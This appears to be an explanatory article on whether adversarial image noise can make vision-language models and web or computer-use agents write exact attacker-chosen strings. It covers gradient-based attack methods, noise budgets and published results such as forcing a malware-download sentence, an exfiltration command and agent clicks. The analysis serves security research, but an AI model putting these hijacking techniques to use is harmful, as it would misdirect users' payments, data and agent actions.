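# Can adversarial noise write exact text into images?

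## How a vision-language model takes in an image and how noise can mislead it

Adversarial noise is a pattern of small pixel changes, barely visible to people, that an attacker computes to change an AI model's answer about an image. Much of the early research concerned image classifiers, which choose one label from a fixed list. Vision-language models take an image and text as input and answer in text. Their answers can contain any string of characters, so an attacker can try to make the model write a web address or an account number as well as a wrong label.

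A shop might use an assistant built on a vision-language model to answer questions about a photograph of a blue jacket with a paper tag that shows the order number 48213. One attacker wants the assistant to say that the jacket is red, and any wording with that meaning will do. Another wants it to give the order number as 48913, which requires all five digits in the right order. Both may alter every pixel slightly, but to a human the jacket must still look blue and the tag must still show 48213. Whether noise can produce that exact wrong number depends largely on how much the attacker knows about the model.

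### From pixels to words

A digital colour image is a grid of pixels, each with three values between 0 and 255 for red, green and blue. An image of 1024 by 1024 pixels holds about 3.1 million values. The textbook *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) divides a typical vision-language model into three parts. A vision encoder turns the image into lists of numbers, a connecting part lets the language model use them, and the language model produces the answer.

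The encoder first cuts the image into small squares called patches. *ResVision* (AllSpark Team, 2026) traces the steps in Qwen3.8, one of Alibaba's models. The model's patches measure 16 by 16 pixels, and a first layer converts each into a list of numbers. A transformer, a network in which every patch's numbers can draw on those of the other patches, then refines the lists. Finally, a small network merges each block of two by two patches into one visual token, the unit that the language model receives. Each token uses 2,048 numbers to represent a square of 32 by 32 pixels, which holds 3,072 colour values.

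Other models divide images differently. According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), Google's open model Gemma 3 takes an image of 896 by 896 pixels, cuts it into 4,096 patches and averages these down to 256 visual tokens. Each token then covers 56 by 56 pixels. Anthropic counts one visual token for every 28 by 28 pixels in its Claude documentation, and OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator* divides a 1024 by 1024 image into 1,024 patches. If the digits on the jacket's tag are each 10 pixels wide, the whole order number is 50 pixels wide. It spans two or three visual tokens in Qwen3.8 but may fit inside one in Gemma 3.

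Small print is hard for such an encoder. The AllSpark Team tried to reconstruct striped patterns from Qwen3.8's numbers at each stage. After the first layer, a simple decoder could still recover stripes close to the finest that the pixels allow. After the full encoder, it recovered at least half of the variation only in patterns that repeat about every 42 pixels or at wider intervals. The strokes of a 10-pixel digit are much finer than that. Some fine detail survives in the visual tokens in a less direct form, but the language model can fail to use it. When the team packed up to 20 small shapes into a strip ten tokens long, a simple classifier read the correct count from the tokens every time. The language model, working from the same kind of tokens, never gave the right count when there were more shapes than tokens.

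The language model receives the visual tokens together with the user's question, which it handles as text tokens (words or pieces of words). It then produces the answer one text token at a time. In Vo's notation, with the image and question added as conditions, the probability of an answer t₁, …, tₙ is a product:

p(t₁, …, tₙ | image, question) = ∏ᵢ p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁, image, question)

At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, picks one and adds it to the text so far. Suppose it writes numbers digit by digit and has reached "The order number is 48". With the clean photograph, the visual tokens make 2 the most likely next digit. The attacker needs the model to write 9, then 1 and 3, and can influence the probabilities only by changing the pixels.

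Some newer models have no separate image encoder. *From Pixels to Words* (2026) describes a design in which image patches pass through a lightweight first layer and then directly into the network that also processes the text. An attacker who has such a model's weights can compute noise for it in the usual way.

### What encoders learn from captions

Many vision encoders come from contrastive training, the method behind OpenAI's CLIP. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) collected 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet and trained an image encoder and a text encoder together. Each encoder turns its input into an embedding, a list of numbers that works like a position in space. Training pulls each image's embedding towards that of its own text and pushes it away from those of the other texts in the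 same batch. As a result, images and texts with similar meanings end up close together. A batch of N pairs contains N true pairings and N² − N false ones, so each CLIP batch of 32,768 pairs contained more than a billion false pairings.

Radford and colleagues first tried to predict the exact words of each caption, but the model learned too slowly. They instead trained CLIP to match each image with the right caption as a whole. A caption such as "blue jacket with a paper tag" is enough to distinguish the photograph from most others, so recording that the order number on the tag is 48213 and not 48913 helps the encoder little. CLIP did learn to recognise some text in images, because text often helps to find the right caption, but its training does not directly reward getting each character right.

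Later models add training of that kind. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes a model built on SigLIP-2, a successor to CLIP-style encoders. The team then trained the encoder and the language model together. The training data included 30 million images collected for text recognition, about as many synthetic images in other languages, and several million documents. This training rewards the encoder for preserving spelling, which CLIP's original training did not. The language model also receives a token for every region of the image, whereas CLIP's training uses a single embedding for the whole image.

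### How an attacker computes the noise

An adversarial perturbation, δ, is the set of changes an attacker adds to an image's pixel values. The noise budget, ε, is the most that any one value may change, usually given as a fraction of 255. This limit is written ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, where ∞ means that only the largest single change counts. The attacker may therefore change all three million values at once, as long as none changes by more than ε. Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*, used 8/255, which they describe as the most common choice. Liu and Lao (2026), in *VisInject*, allowed 16/255. A larger budget lets the attacker change the image more but makes the noise easier to see.

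The standard way to find the perturbation is projected gradient descent. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, argued that it is about as strong as any attack that relies on gradients alone. The attacker first chooses a loss, a number that gets smaller as the model's behaviour approaches the goal. To force a string, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to that string, which turns the product above into a sum with one term for each text token. The gradient of the loss tells the attacker, for every pixel value, whether raising it slightly would increase or decrease the loss. Each round moves every value a small step in the helpful direction and then brings back any value that has left the budget:

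xₜ₊₁ = Π[ xₜ − α · sign(∇ₓ L(xₜ, y)) ]

Here xₜ is the image after t rounds, y is the target, L is the loss, ∇ₓ L is its gradient with respect to the pixels, α is the step size, and Π is the projection that brings values back within the budget. Mądry and colleagues use a plus sign instead of the minus because their attacker wants to increase the loss on the correct label, while an attacker who chooses a target wants to decrease the loss on that target.

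For example, a pixel on the jacket's sleeve might have a blue value of 120. With a budget of 8/255, the attack can move that value anywhere between 112 and 128. If the gradient keeps favouring less blue, four steps of 2/255 lower it to 118, 116, 114 and 112. A fifth would lower it to 110, but the projection returns it to 112. A pixel that started at 3 could fall only to 0, because the result must still be a valid image. The sleeve pixel has changed by about 3 per cent of the full range and is still plainly blue. The attack makes millions of changes of this size without turning the jacket red, and the gradient coordinates them so that their combined effect on the visual tokens favours the word "red". Random noise of the same strength is not coordinated in this way.

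The image also has to reach the model roughly as the attacker computed it. Saving a picture rounds every pixel value to a whole number, and many services resize or compress uploads. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems* that JPEG compression can wipe out small perturbations, and they include this compression in the system they attack.

### What the attacker knows

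Computing the gradient requires the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the target model's weights, which anyone can get if the developer has published them. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026), a survey, notes that researchers commonly use this setting to find the upper bound of a model's vulnerability.

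Companies that sell access to a model usually keep its weights private. An attacker can then try a transfer attack, which computes the noise on a surrogate, an open model that may resemble the victim, and then shows the finished image to the victim. With CLIP as the surrogate, Zhao and colleagues move the image's embedding towards either that of the target sentence or that of a picture an image generator has made from the sentence. Both losses measure closeness of meaning on the surrogate and have no term for the individual characters of the victim's answer. The surrogate can also be a complete vision-language model, as in Liu and Lao's work. The loss can then include the exact target string, but it still measures the surrogate's answers and not those of an unknown victim. Jain and colleagues call an attack gray-box when the attacker knows one component of the victim, such as the vision encoder,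 but not the rest.

An attacker may also send images to the victim model and learn from its replies. If the service returns only text, the attacker cannot see gradients or probabilities. Sun and colleagues designed an attack for this setting against DeepSeek-OCR, a model that transcribes document pages. They make two copies of the image, one with a random pattern added and one with the same pattern subtracted, and compare how closely the two transcriptions resemble the target text. Repeating this with q patterns takes 2q queries per step and gives a rough estimate of the gradient.

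They measure resemblance as twice the number of characters in matching blocks, divided by the combined length of the two strings. By this measure, the true order number, 48213, already scores 0.8 against the target, 48913, because four of the five digits match. The signal is also coarse, so the attacker learns nothing from a pair of queries if the added and subtracted patterns lead to the same transcription.

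A rendered-text attack, or typographic attack, needs none of this computation, nor does it need the model's weights or a surrogate. The attacker draws legible words into the image, for example a second tag that reads 48913. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Images and vision*, the company's models can understand text in an image, and the attack exploits this ordinary ability. Its weakness is that people can often read the words too.

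### What counts as success

A disturbance is any change in the model's answer, whether or not the attacker chose it, such as describing the jacket as a pile of laundry. A semantic shift is a change towards the attacker's chosen meaning or category without the exact wording, such as calling the jacket crimson when the attacker wanted "red". An exact match requires every character of the target string. A semantic shift is enough for the attacker who wants "red", but it is useless to one who wants the order number 48913, because 48914 belongs to someone else's order.

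Published success rates can refer to any of these, depending on the scoring rule. Zhao and colleagues compare the embedding of the model's reply with that of the target text, which measures semantic shift. Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Image Hijacks*, used the strictest rule when they tried to force a sentence containing a web address. The entire reply had to equal the target, ignoring spaces at either end, because a garbled address would be useless. Liu and Lao give each reply two grades, one for how far it departs from the normal answer and one for how much of the target it delivers. The lower delivery grades cover semantic shifts, namely fragments of the theme and related phrases, such as "account number" where the target was "card number". The top grade also accepts nearly verbatim wording, so it is slightly looser than an exact match.

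An exact match doesn't show how the string got into the answer. Noise may make the model output 48913, or it may make the model read 48913 as something present in the picture. Bailey and colleagues optimised their image to produce one fixed sentence whatever the user asked, so a question about cooking should get the same sentence as a question about the picture. This is control over the output, and it gives no evidence that the model represents those words as text in the image.

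A test of reading would ask the assistant to transcribe the tag, say where on the jacket the number is and give the number's last two digits, and would check that it still describes the jacket as blue. Sun and colleagues come closer to this than most, since their victim model's whole task is transcription. Most experiments, including Liu and Lao's, check only what appears in the reply, so they test output rather than reading. Users would soon notice that something is wrong with an assistant that answers every question with 48913, but one that had misread the tag could answer everything else correctly and still enter the wrong number in a refund form.

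## Why an address is harder to plant than a colour

Targets can be compared by the number of bits needed to specify them. Choosing one of N equally likely options takes log₂ N bits. English has 11 basic colour words, so naming one takes about 3.5 bits. A random five-digit order number takes 16.6 bits. An Ethereum address, which identifies an account on the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, has 40 hexadecimal characters (the digits 0 to 9 and the letters a to f) after a fixed prefix. There are about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸ possible addresses. Each character takes 4 bits, so a random address takes 160 bits.

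An attacker who wants "red" can succeed with many different wordings, whose probabilities add up, whereas only one sequence of 40 characters counts as the right address. Noise that makes the model output a random colour will also produce "red" about once in 11 tries, but a chosen address will practically never appear by accident.

If an attack gets each character right with probability q, independently of the others, it gets a whole string of n characters right with probability qⁿ. For a 40-character address, 90 per cent accuracy per character gives a success rate of about 1.5 per cent, 95 per cent gives 13 per cent, and 99 per cent gives 67 per cent. To succeed half the time, the attack needs 98.3 per cent accuracy per character. The five-digit order number is easier to plant, since 90 per cent accuracy per digit gets it right 59 per cent of the time.

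Real errors are rarely independent, and the same average accuracy per character can go with very different success rates. If an attack produces ten 40-character addresses, nine of them perfect and one with every character wrong, its accuracy per character and its success rate are both 90 per cent. If all ten addresses have four wrong characters each, the accuracy is the same but the success rate is zero.

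### Common phrases and random strings

The loss that an attacker lowers to force a string is a sum over the string's tokens. With logarithms to base 2, it reads:

−log₂ p(t₁, …, tₙ | image, question) = Σᵢ −log₂ p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁, image, question)

Each term measures, in bits, how unlikely the next token is under the model. It is 0 if the token is certain, 1 if its probability is one half, and about 10 if its probability is one in a thousand. To get the string more often than not, the attacker has to bring the sum below 1 bit.

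The language prior, a model's tendency to produce likely words, makes a familiar phrase much easier to plant. If noise raises the probability of "None" as the first word of an answer to 60 per cent, the model may then continue with "of", "the" and "above" at 98, 99 and 95 per cent without further help from the noise. "None of the above" then comes out 55 per cent of the time. The prior doesn't help with a random 40-character address, because even after 20 correct characters it gives each of the 16 possible next characters a chance of about 6 per cent. To reach the same 55 per cent overall, the noise must raise the right character to about 98.5 per cent at all 40 positions. A web address made of ordinary words is harder to plant than a familiar phrase but easier than a random address.

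Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, measured how much the prior contributes. They placed a single vector, which is a list of numbers, in front of a language model's input. Keeping the model's weights fixed, they adjusted the vector by gradient descent until the model reproduced a chosen text. With Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, one vector could hold up to 1,568 tokens of book text but only 792 tokens of randomly chosen words. The vector supplied nearly the same amount of information in both cases, about 4,900 bits for the book text and 4,500 for the random words. The book passages could be longer because the model predicted many of their words unaided. Both bit counts are far above the 160 bits of an address.

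Kuratov and colleagues measured these lengths under teacher forcing, which supplies the correct earlier tokens at every step, and required 99 per cent of the tokens to be right. In real use, the model continues from whatever it has written, including its mistakes. *Progressive Cramming* (Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B got 99.1 per cent of the tokens right under teacher forcing, but only 0.4 per cent when it wrote freely. The few errors under teacher forcing were almost all in the first two tokens, so when the model wrote freely, the rest of the text followed from a wrong beginning.

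In another set of runs, accuracy was 99.96 per cent under teacher forcing but averaged 40 per cent in free writing. The free-writing results varied so widely that most texts must have come out either almost whole or hardly at all. An attacker who watches only the average loss could therefore think the attack has nearly succeeded when the model never starts the string.

Tarasov and colleagues removed the problem by optimising the vector for the first token alone until the model reproduced it perfectly, then adding the second token, and so on, stopping when the model could no longer reproduce the whole sequence perfectly. Llama-3.1-8B then wrote an average of 1,438 tokens without error. Someone who can write numbers directly into a language model's input can therefore make it write long exact strings. An attacker who controls only an image has to get the same effect through the vision encoder,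 with small pixel changes.

### Whether the pixels have room for an address

It is tempting to think that faint noise simply has too little room for 160 bits. A small colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. With a noise budget of 8/255, each value can move by up to 8 levels in either direction or stay where it is, which makes 17 options, or about 4.09 bits. The total is

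150,528 × log₂ 17 ≈ 615,000 bits,

or enough for more than 3,800 addresses. Values close to 0 or 255 have fewer options, and JPEG compression destroys part of the pattern, but the noise could lose 99.9 per cent of this room and still have space for three addresses.

Invisible watermarks show that faint changes to an image can carry characters. *Watermarking Images in Self-Supervised Latent Spaces* (2021) describes a method that hides 30 bits in an image, enough for six characters at 5 bits each. Decoding errors became more common as the mark got fainter. The method works because the decoder is built to match the mark, whereas nobody has trained an ordinary vision-language model to look for such a code.

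A watermark's designer can also add redundant bits that let the decoder correct errors. *Video Seal* (2024), a paper on video watermarks, treats each hidden bit as a channel that flips the bit with probability p. In theory, n such channels can carry n × [1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)] bits without error. So 64 bits read with 90 per cent accuracy can carry about 34 bits reliably, and 128 bits read with 80 per cent accuracy can carry about 36. A vision-language model has no such error correction for the addresses it writes. If it got each of an address's 160 bits right 90 per cent of the time, independently, the whole address would be correct about once in 20 million attempts.

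The language model has enough room as well. Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, changed the numbers that a language model converts its input tokens into, to try to make it continue with a random sequence of tokens. Because the targets were random, the language prior could not help. In the Pythia family of open models, the attacker needed to control between 15 and 25 bits of input for each bit of output. The highest ratio among the eight models he tested was 49, for Microsoft's Phi-1. At that ratio, an address would need about 7,800 bits of input, or just over 1 per cent of what the small image offers. An attack through pixels would probably need a higher ratio, because Fort had direct access to the language model's input and set no noise budget. But the ratio would have to be about 80 times Phi-1's before an address no longer fitted.

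All of these figures are upper limits. An image with room for 615,000 bits has about 2⁶¹⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible noisy versions. But the model may give the same answer to many of them, or even describe them all as a blue jacket, so there may be no version that leads to the address the attacker wants.

### How much drawn text a model can read

For comparison, images of real text show how many characters can pass through the visual tokens. In *DeepSeek-OCR*, Wei, Sun and Li (2025) introduced the transcription model that Sun and colleagues later attacked. To test how few visual tokens are enough to recover a page of text, they resized 100 English pages so that the encoder produced either 64 or 100 visual tokens per page. They then divided the number of text tokens on each page by the number of visual tokens to get a compression ratio.

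In their summary, Wei and colleagues report a precision of 97 per cent at ratios below 10 and about 60 per cent at a ratio of 20. The detailed results support the first figure well, with an average precision of 97.1 per cent across the 77 pages that had ratios below 10 at 100 visual tokens. The second figure rests on only four pages, which had a ratio of 19.7 and a precision of 59.1 per cent. For ratios between 10 and 12, they report about 90 per cent, while the individual groups of pages range from 89.8 to 96.5 per cent.

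In *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?*, Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026) repeated the test independently. For pages of the same lengths, their results were within about two percentage points of the originals in every group but one, where they measured a higher precision (91.9 per cent instead of 83.8). The compression result therefore holds for ordinary English. A visual token can stand for nearly ten text tokens, so an address would need only a few visual tokens.

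Liang and colleagues also drew pages of meaningless "words" made of 2 to 10 random letters in upper and lower case. With 64 visual tokens, precision fell from 88.0 per cent on ordinary text to 19.8 per cent on random text. With 100 tokens it fell from 95.2 to 42.1 per cent, and with 256 tokens from 97.9 to 61.7 per cent. When they scrambled single words in ordinary sentences, the model sometimes corrected them, for example by reading "ayreadl" as "already". Such a correction might be welcome in correspondence, but it would be an error in an account number.

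Other models that go directly from image to text showed the same weakness. Qwen2.5-VL 72B, a large general model from Alibaba, dropped from 98.7 to 56.8 per cent, and MonkeyOCR 3B from 97.4 to 80.0 per cent. PaddleOCR-v5, a conventional system that locates text and recognises it in separate steps, dropped only from 94.4 to 89.5 per cent, so most of the random letters were legible in the images. Some of the errors may come from confusing upper and lower case, since letters such as "o" and "O" differ mainly in size. A lower-case hexadecimal address avoids this problem.

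In *Glyph*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) drew long texts as images for a vision-language model to read. They left a task with UUIDs, which are identifiers of 32 hexadecimal digits, out of their evaluation because it was too hard for such models. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro, then among the strongest, often failed to copy a drawn UUID. Typical errors were characters in the wrong order or mistaken for others. Cheng and colleagues suggest that such strings are rare in the training data or that the encoders lose the necessary detail. Newer models may well do better, but these results show that a model can miscopy a string that is plainly visible.

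### Whether noise can act as characters

Models have learned to read the shapes of drawn letters. DeepSeek-OCR's training data, for example, included 30 million document pages with their text. No comparable training links faint noise to letters, so the noise has to produce the address in some other way. It might shift the visual tokens towards those that a drawn address would produce, so that the model reads the address. Or it might make the model output the address even though nothing in the visual tokens resembles text.

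The experiments with single vectors show that a language model can output a string without reading it anywhere. Tarasov and colleagues tested whether their vectors contained the text in a form the model could use. They put a vector in front of the original passage and gave the model multiple-choice tasks. Accuracy fell even though the full passage was still there, and performance collapsed almost entirely when the model had to write out its answers. They concluded that the vector makes the model recite the text but does not encode its meaning. They also found that optimising from the same starting point with different settings produced vectors that worked equally well for the same text but were far apart and almost at right angles to one another.

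If noise in images works similarly, many unrelated patterns could make one model output the same address, and nothing would make another model decode any of them as an address. That would explain how noise made using one model's weights could produce exact strings in that model but not in others. But these experiments changed vectors, not pixels, and it is still unknown whether a vision-language model ever decodes imperceptible noise as characters.

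### How scoring can hide a wrong address

Even a careful experiment can give a misleading success rate if the score rewards near misses. Written as a formula, the similarity ratio that Sun and colleagues use is

ρ(a, b) = 2M / (|a| + |b|),

where |a| and |b| are the lengths of the two strings and M is the number of characters in matching blocks. If one of an address's 40 characters is wrong, M is 39 and the ratio is 78/80, or 0.975. That looks like an almost perfect result, but a payment to that address would not reach the attacker.

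The ratio can also make a success look like a failure. If the model writes a complete 40-character address in the middle of a 200-character reply, M is 40 and the ratio is 80/240, or 0.33. Edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into the other, has the same weakness when applied to the whole reply. The table compares four possible replies to an attack targeting a 40-character address.

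| Reply | Reply equals the target | Reply contains the target | Edit distance | Similarity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The correct address alone | yes | yes | 0 | 1.000 |
| The address with one wrong character | no | no | 1 | 0.975 |
| The address with its first character missing | no | no | 1 | 0.987 |
| A 200-character reply with the correct address in it | no | yes | 160 | 0.333 |

Searching the reply for the exact string gives the right verdict in all four cases. Bailey and colleagues used a stricter test, requiring the whole reply to equal the target. That test rejects the last reply, although a user could still copy the address from it. Edit distance is a useful addition because it separates an attack that misses by one character from one that produces nothing similar. It can also show how hard it is to reproduce text exactly even without an attack. Wei and colleagues measured an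 edit distance of about 5 per cent of the text's length for DeepSeek-OCR with 256 visual tokens, on English text from varied documents. If those errors were spread evenly, a 40-character string would come through intact about 11 per cent of the time.

Similarity is least informative when the target is a whole page with one small change. If an attacker wants to change one digit of an order number on a 4,000-character page, the unaltered transcription already scores 0.99975 against the target. Sun and colleagues therefore require the difference to shrink to a twentieth of its starting value, which in this example requires an exact match with the target. They also check whether the chosen field has the new value, and use edit distance for the final evaluation so that they don't grade the attack on the measure it was optimised to improve.

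Keyword matching looks for a word or phrase from a list. In their strictest definition, Liu and Lao count a target as delivered if the reply contains the phrase or one of a few close variants. This suits a phrase such as "card number", which still serves its purpose if the wording varies slightly. But if the target is a wallet address, matching on a keyword such as "wallet" would accept any reply that mentions one, even if the address is wrong. The reply to the clean image needs checking too, since a screenshot may already contain the keyword.

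A language-model judge is well suited to semantic shifts because it can match "crimson" with "red". The judge grades how well the reply matches the target, and the researchers count every grade above a threshold as a success. A threshold low enough to accept paraphrases may also accept an address with a wrong character. Liu and Lao used DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge and compared its grades with those of Claude Opus 4.7 on 110 pairs of replies. Agreement on delivery of the target was 0.77 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. They call Claude the human labeller, but the figure measures agreement between two models, which could both accept near misses. A plain string comparison costs less and is more reliable than either model for checking a random identifier.

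## Forcing exact strings with access to the model's weights

An attacker who has a model's weights can make it write an exact sentence by slightly changing an image's pixels. Researchers have done this with several open models, in some cases counting only perfect matches as successes. Their experiments show that this control breaks easily, for example when the altered part of the image moves.

### One image for every prompt

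An attacker who puts a picture on a website doesn't know what people will ask an assistant about it. The noise therefore has to produce the target string for many different prompts. Bailey and colleagues add up the loss over a large set of user prompts, U, and look for the noise that makes the sum as small as possible:

minimise Σᵤ −log p(t₁, …, tₙ | x + δ, u) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here x is the clean image, u runs through the prompts in U, and t₁, …, tₙ is the target string. Each term is the target's cross-entropy loss for one prompt. For the photograph of the jacket, U might contain a question about its colour, a request for a poem and a multiplication problem, all with the same wrong order number as the target. Noise that works only for the question about colour leaves the other two terms large, so gradient descent favours noise that works whatever the user asks.

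Bailey and colleagues attacked LLaVA-13B, an open model that combines a CLIP vision encoder with Meta's Llama 2. They tried to make it output a nine-word sentence telling the user to download a guide from a malware site, including the site's address. The prompts came from Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 instructions. They optimised each image for up to 12 hours on one GPU and rounded the final pixel values to whole numbers.

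A low loss doesn't guarantee that the model will write the sentence unaided, so the researchers tested each image with 100 further instructions. They kept the version that produced the exact sentence most often and tested it with another 1,000 instructions.

The table gives their success rates. The last column is for a harder target, a command that would email the user's request to the attacker. The model had to write every character of the command correctly and copy the request into it.

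| What the attacker may change | Exact sentence | Command with the user's request |
|---|---|---|
| Every pixel value, by up to 32/255 | 100% | 96% |
| Every pixel value, by up to 16/255 | 99% | 90% |
| Every pixel value, by up to 8/255 | 99% | 73% |
| Every pixel value, by up to 4/255 | 94% | 80% |
| Every pixel value, by up to 2/255 | 0% | 0% |
| Every pixel value, by up to 1/255 | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed patch, 100 pixels wide (20% of the image) | 100% | 92% |
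| Fixed patch, 80 pixels wide (13%) | 100% | 79% |
| Fixed patch, 60 pixels wide (7%) | 95% | 4% |
| Fixed patch, 40 pixels wide (3%) | 0% | 0% |
| Moving patch, 200 pixels wide (80%) | 99% | 36% |
| Moving patch, 160 pixels wide (51%) | 98% | 0% |
| Moving patch, 120 pixels wide (29%) | 0% | 0% |
| Every pixel value, without limit | 100% | 100% |
| Nothing (original image) | 0% | 0% |

The attack on the sentence works at 4/255 and above, and fails completely at 2/255 and 1/255. At 2/255, each value still has five options, so an image of this size can hold about 350,000 bits. That is far more than the 58-character sentence needs, so lack of room can't explain the failure. Such small changes may be unable to move the visual tokens far enough, or the search may have missed noise that would work. Bailey and colleagues tuned the attack on a photograph of the Eiffel Tower, so the threshold may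 be different for other pictures.

The target sentence is ordinary English, so the language prior helps the model produce it. To test whether the attack also works with unlikely words, the researchers repeated the email attack with a new template for each of five random photographs. Each template had four random dictionary words, such as "hexapartite" and "jockeyism", two before the user's request and two after it. With a budget of 32/255, the attack succeeded 90 per cent of the time on average, compared with 96 per cent for the email command. If the dictionary has 100,000 words, four random ones take about 66 bits to specify, which is well short of the 160 bits of a wallet address but far more than the prior could supply.

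For comparison, Bailey and colleagues left out the image and optimised 32 text tokens to add to each prompt. This produced the exact sentence only 13.5 per cent of the time. Most of the replies contained the sentence but continued with other text, so counting every reply that contained it would have given a much higher rate.

Forcing a fixed sentence was much easier than planting a false belief. Bailey and colleagues also computed noise to make the model answer as though the Eiffel Tower stood in Rome, and tested it on 20 questions. At 8/255, the attack succeeded on 5 per cent of the questions, whereas the fixed sentence had appeared 99 per cent of the time. Success on the questions rose to 40 per cent at 32/255 and 85 per cent with no limit on the noise. A false belief requires a different answer to each question, such as naming the Tiber as the river beside the tower, while the fixed sentence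 is always the same.

In informal tests, they also tried to move the image's embedding close to that of a written instruction, but could not get it close enough to affect the model's behaviour. The successful noise therefore seems more likely to trigger a recitation than to work as a hidden written instruction. In this it would resemble the optimised vectors that make a language model repeat a text without making its content usable.

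Schlarmann and Hein (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, added noise to images to replace their captions with text of the attacker's choice. Such text could direct readers to a malicious web address. Bailey and colleagues list this work among the attacks that force a specific string within a noise budget, but note that it does not clearly show that one image works across many prompts. This limitation matters less for a captioning service, which may use the same prompt every time.

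### Control over individual tokens

Wang, Wang and colleagues introduced the Vision-language model Manipulation Attack in *Attention! Your Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated* (2025). It computes noise for one prompt, one image and one target at a time, which is easier than finding noise that works for every prompt.

The attack also changes how the search stays within the noise budget. Instead of bringing stray pixel values back after each step, Wang and colleagues write each value as

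x = x_low + σ(z) · (x_high − x_low)

where x_low and x_high are the lowest and highest values that the budget allows, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) always lies between 0 and 1. The attack adjusts z, which can be any number. For the pixel on the jacket's sleeve, which may range from 112 to 128, z = 0 gives 120 and z = 2 gives about 126. No value of z can take the pixel outside its range. The attack also uses momentum, which averages recent gradients so that a single misleading one has less effect.

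Without either change, the attack succeeded 71 per cent of the time on Phi-3, an open Microsoft model, and took 104 rounds on average. With both changes, it succeeded 96 per cent of the time and took 26 rounds.

Ordinary projected gradient descent can force strings within a noise budget. Bailey and colleagues used it on a LLaVA model and reached success rates of 94 to 100 per cent at budgets of 4/255 and above. Wang and colleagues, however, could not produce effective noise with it when they tried random pairs of prompts and images on LLaVA.

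The main test combined five prompts, ten images and ten target texts on each of four open models: LLaVA, Qwen2-VL, Phi-3 and DeepSeek-VL. Wang and colleagues report an average success rate of 90.25 per cent, although the individual results average 90.75 per cent. Rates for single prompts ranged from 78 to 100 per cent. One target was the full name of an academic conference, which the models wrote when asked to describe the picture.

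These rates are harder to interpret than those from Image Hijacks. Wang and colleagues say that string matching would suit this test, but they define success using GPT-4o's judgment of whether a reply meets the criterion. Some near misses may therefore have counted as successes.

The same doubt applies to their test that most resembles forcing a random identifier. To protect artworks from unauthorised processing by AI, they added noise to 874 Van Gogh paintings so that a model asked to describe one would write a random sequence of tokens instead. The noise protected 78 to 90 per cent of the paintings at 4/255, depending on the model, and 93 to 99 per cent at 16/255. Any nonsensical output would protect a painting, so these figures don't establish that the models wrote the chosen sequences exactly.

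### Whether shorter targets are easier

Wang and colleagues found longer targets harder to force. An experiment with web agents, models that operate a browser for a user, seems to support this. *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack called WebMirage. It alters one picture on a page, such as a product photograph, so that the agent chooses that product over others that also fit the user's request.

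An agent's reply usually contains reasoning and a short command, such as a click on the item labelled 3. The agent's software extracts the command and discards the rest. Han and colleagues first computed the loss over the whole reply, then only over the tokens that determine the click. The average target shrank from 88.0 to 9.5 tokens, and the average success rate rose from 70.4 to 91.9 per cent. The table shows the four agent set-ups, two of which are versions of VisualWebArena, a test environment for web agents.

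| Agent | Whole reply: tokens | Whole reply: success | Command only: tokens | Command only: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeeAct | 59 | 74.5% | 16 | 90.0% |
| WebVoyager | 65 | 63.5% | 6 | 85.4% |
| VisualWebArena, page structure as text | 125 | 70.8% | 8 | 96.2% |
| VisualWebArena, marks on the screenshot | 103 | 72.6% | 8 | 95.8% |

Besides being shorter, the short targets left out exactly the tokens that have no effect on the click, so the attack could concentrate on those that do. Searches with short targets converged after an average of 441 passes through the training data, while all four searches with long targets were still unfinished at the limit of 1,500. More computing time might have narrowed the gap.

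Shorter targets did not consistently do better in either half of the table. Among the commands, WebVoyager's were the shortest and had the lowest success rate. Among the whole replies, the longest targets, at 125 tokens, did better than those of 65 tokens.

Success in both cases also meant that the agent made the intended click, so the 70.4 per cent does not measure how often agents wrote an 88-token reply exactly. The experiment provides little evidence about how much harder a 40-character address would be than a 10-character one. It does show that an attacker should leave unimportant text out of the target.

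One defence that Han and colleagues tested replaced simple labels such as "A" with new random six-character hexadecimal codes at every step, so that noise prepared in advance could not target a known label. On shopping tasks, this reduced the attack's success rate from 93.8 to 11.7 per cent. But it also reduced the agents' accuracy without any attack from 100 to 15.9 per cent, because the models could hardly use the codes.

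### What happens when the image moves

Noise that forces a string perfectly in one position can fail in another. *AgentHijack* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) placed patches of 700 by 500 pixels on web pages and tested them on computer-use agents, which control a computer by looking at screenshots. Each patch was computed using the weights of the attacked model and could differ from an ordinary picture by up to about 32/255. The target string was a command for the agent to type into a terminal.

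The model wrote the full target string in 11 of 12 attempts with the patch in its original position, but in none of 96 attempts with the patch moved to eight surrounding positions. A likely reason is that a vision encoder divides the screenshot along a fixed grid. When the patch moves, its pixels fall into different squares, and the encoder assigns those squares different positions in the image, so the pixel changes no longer work together as they did in the original place.

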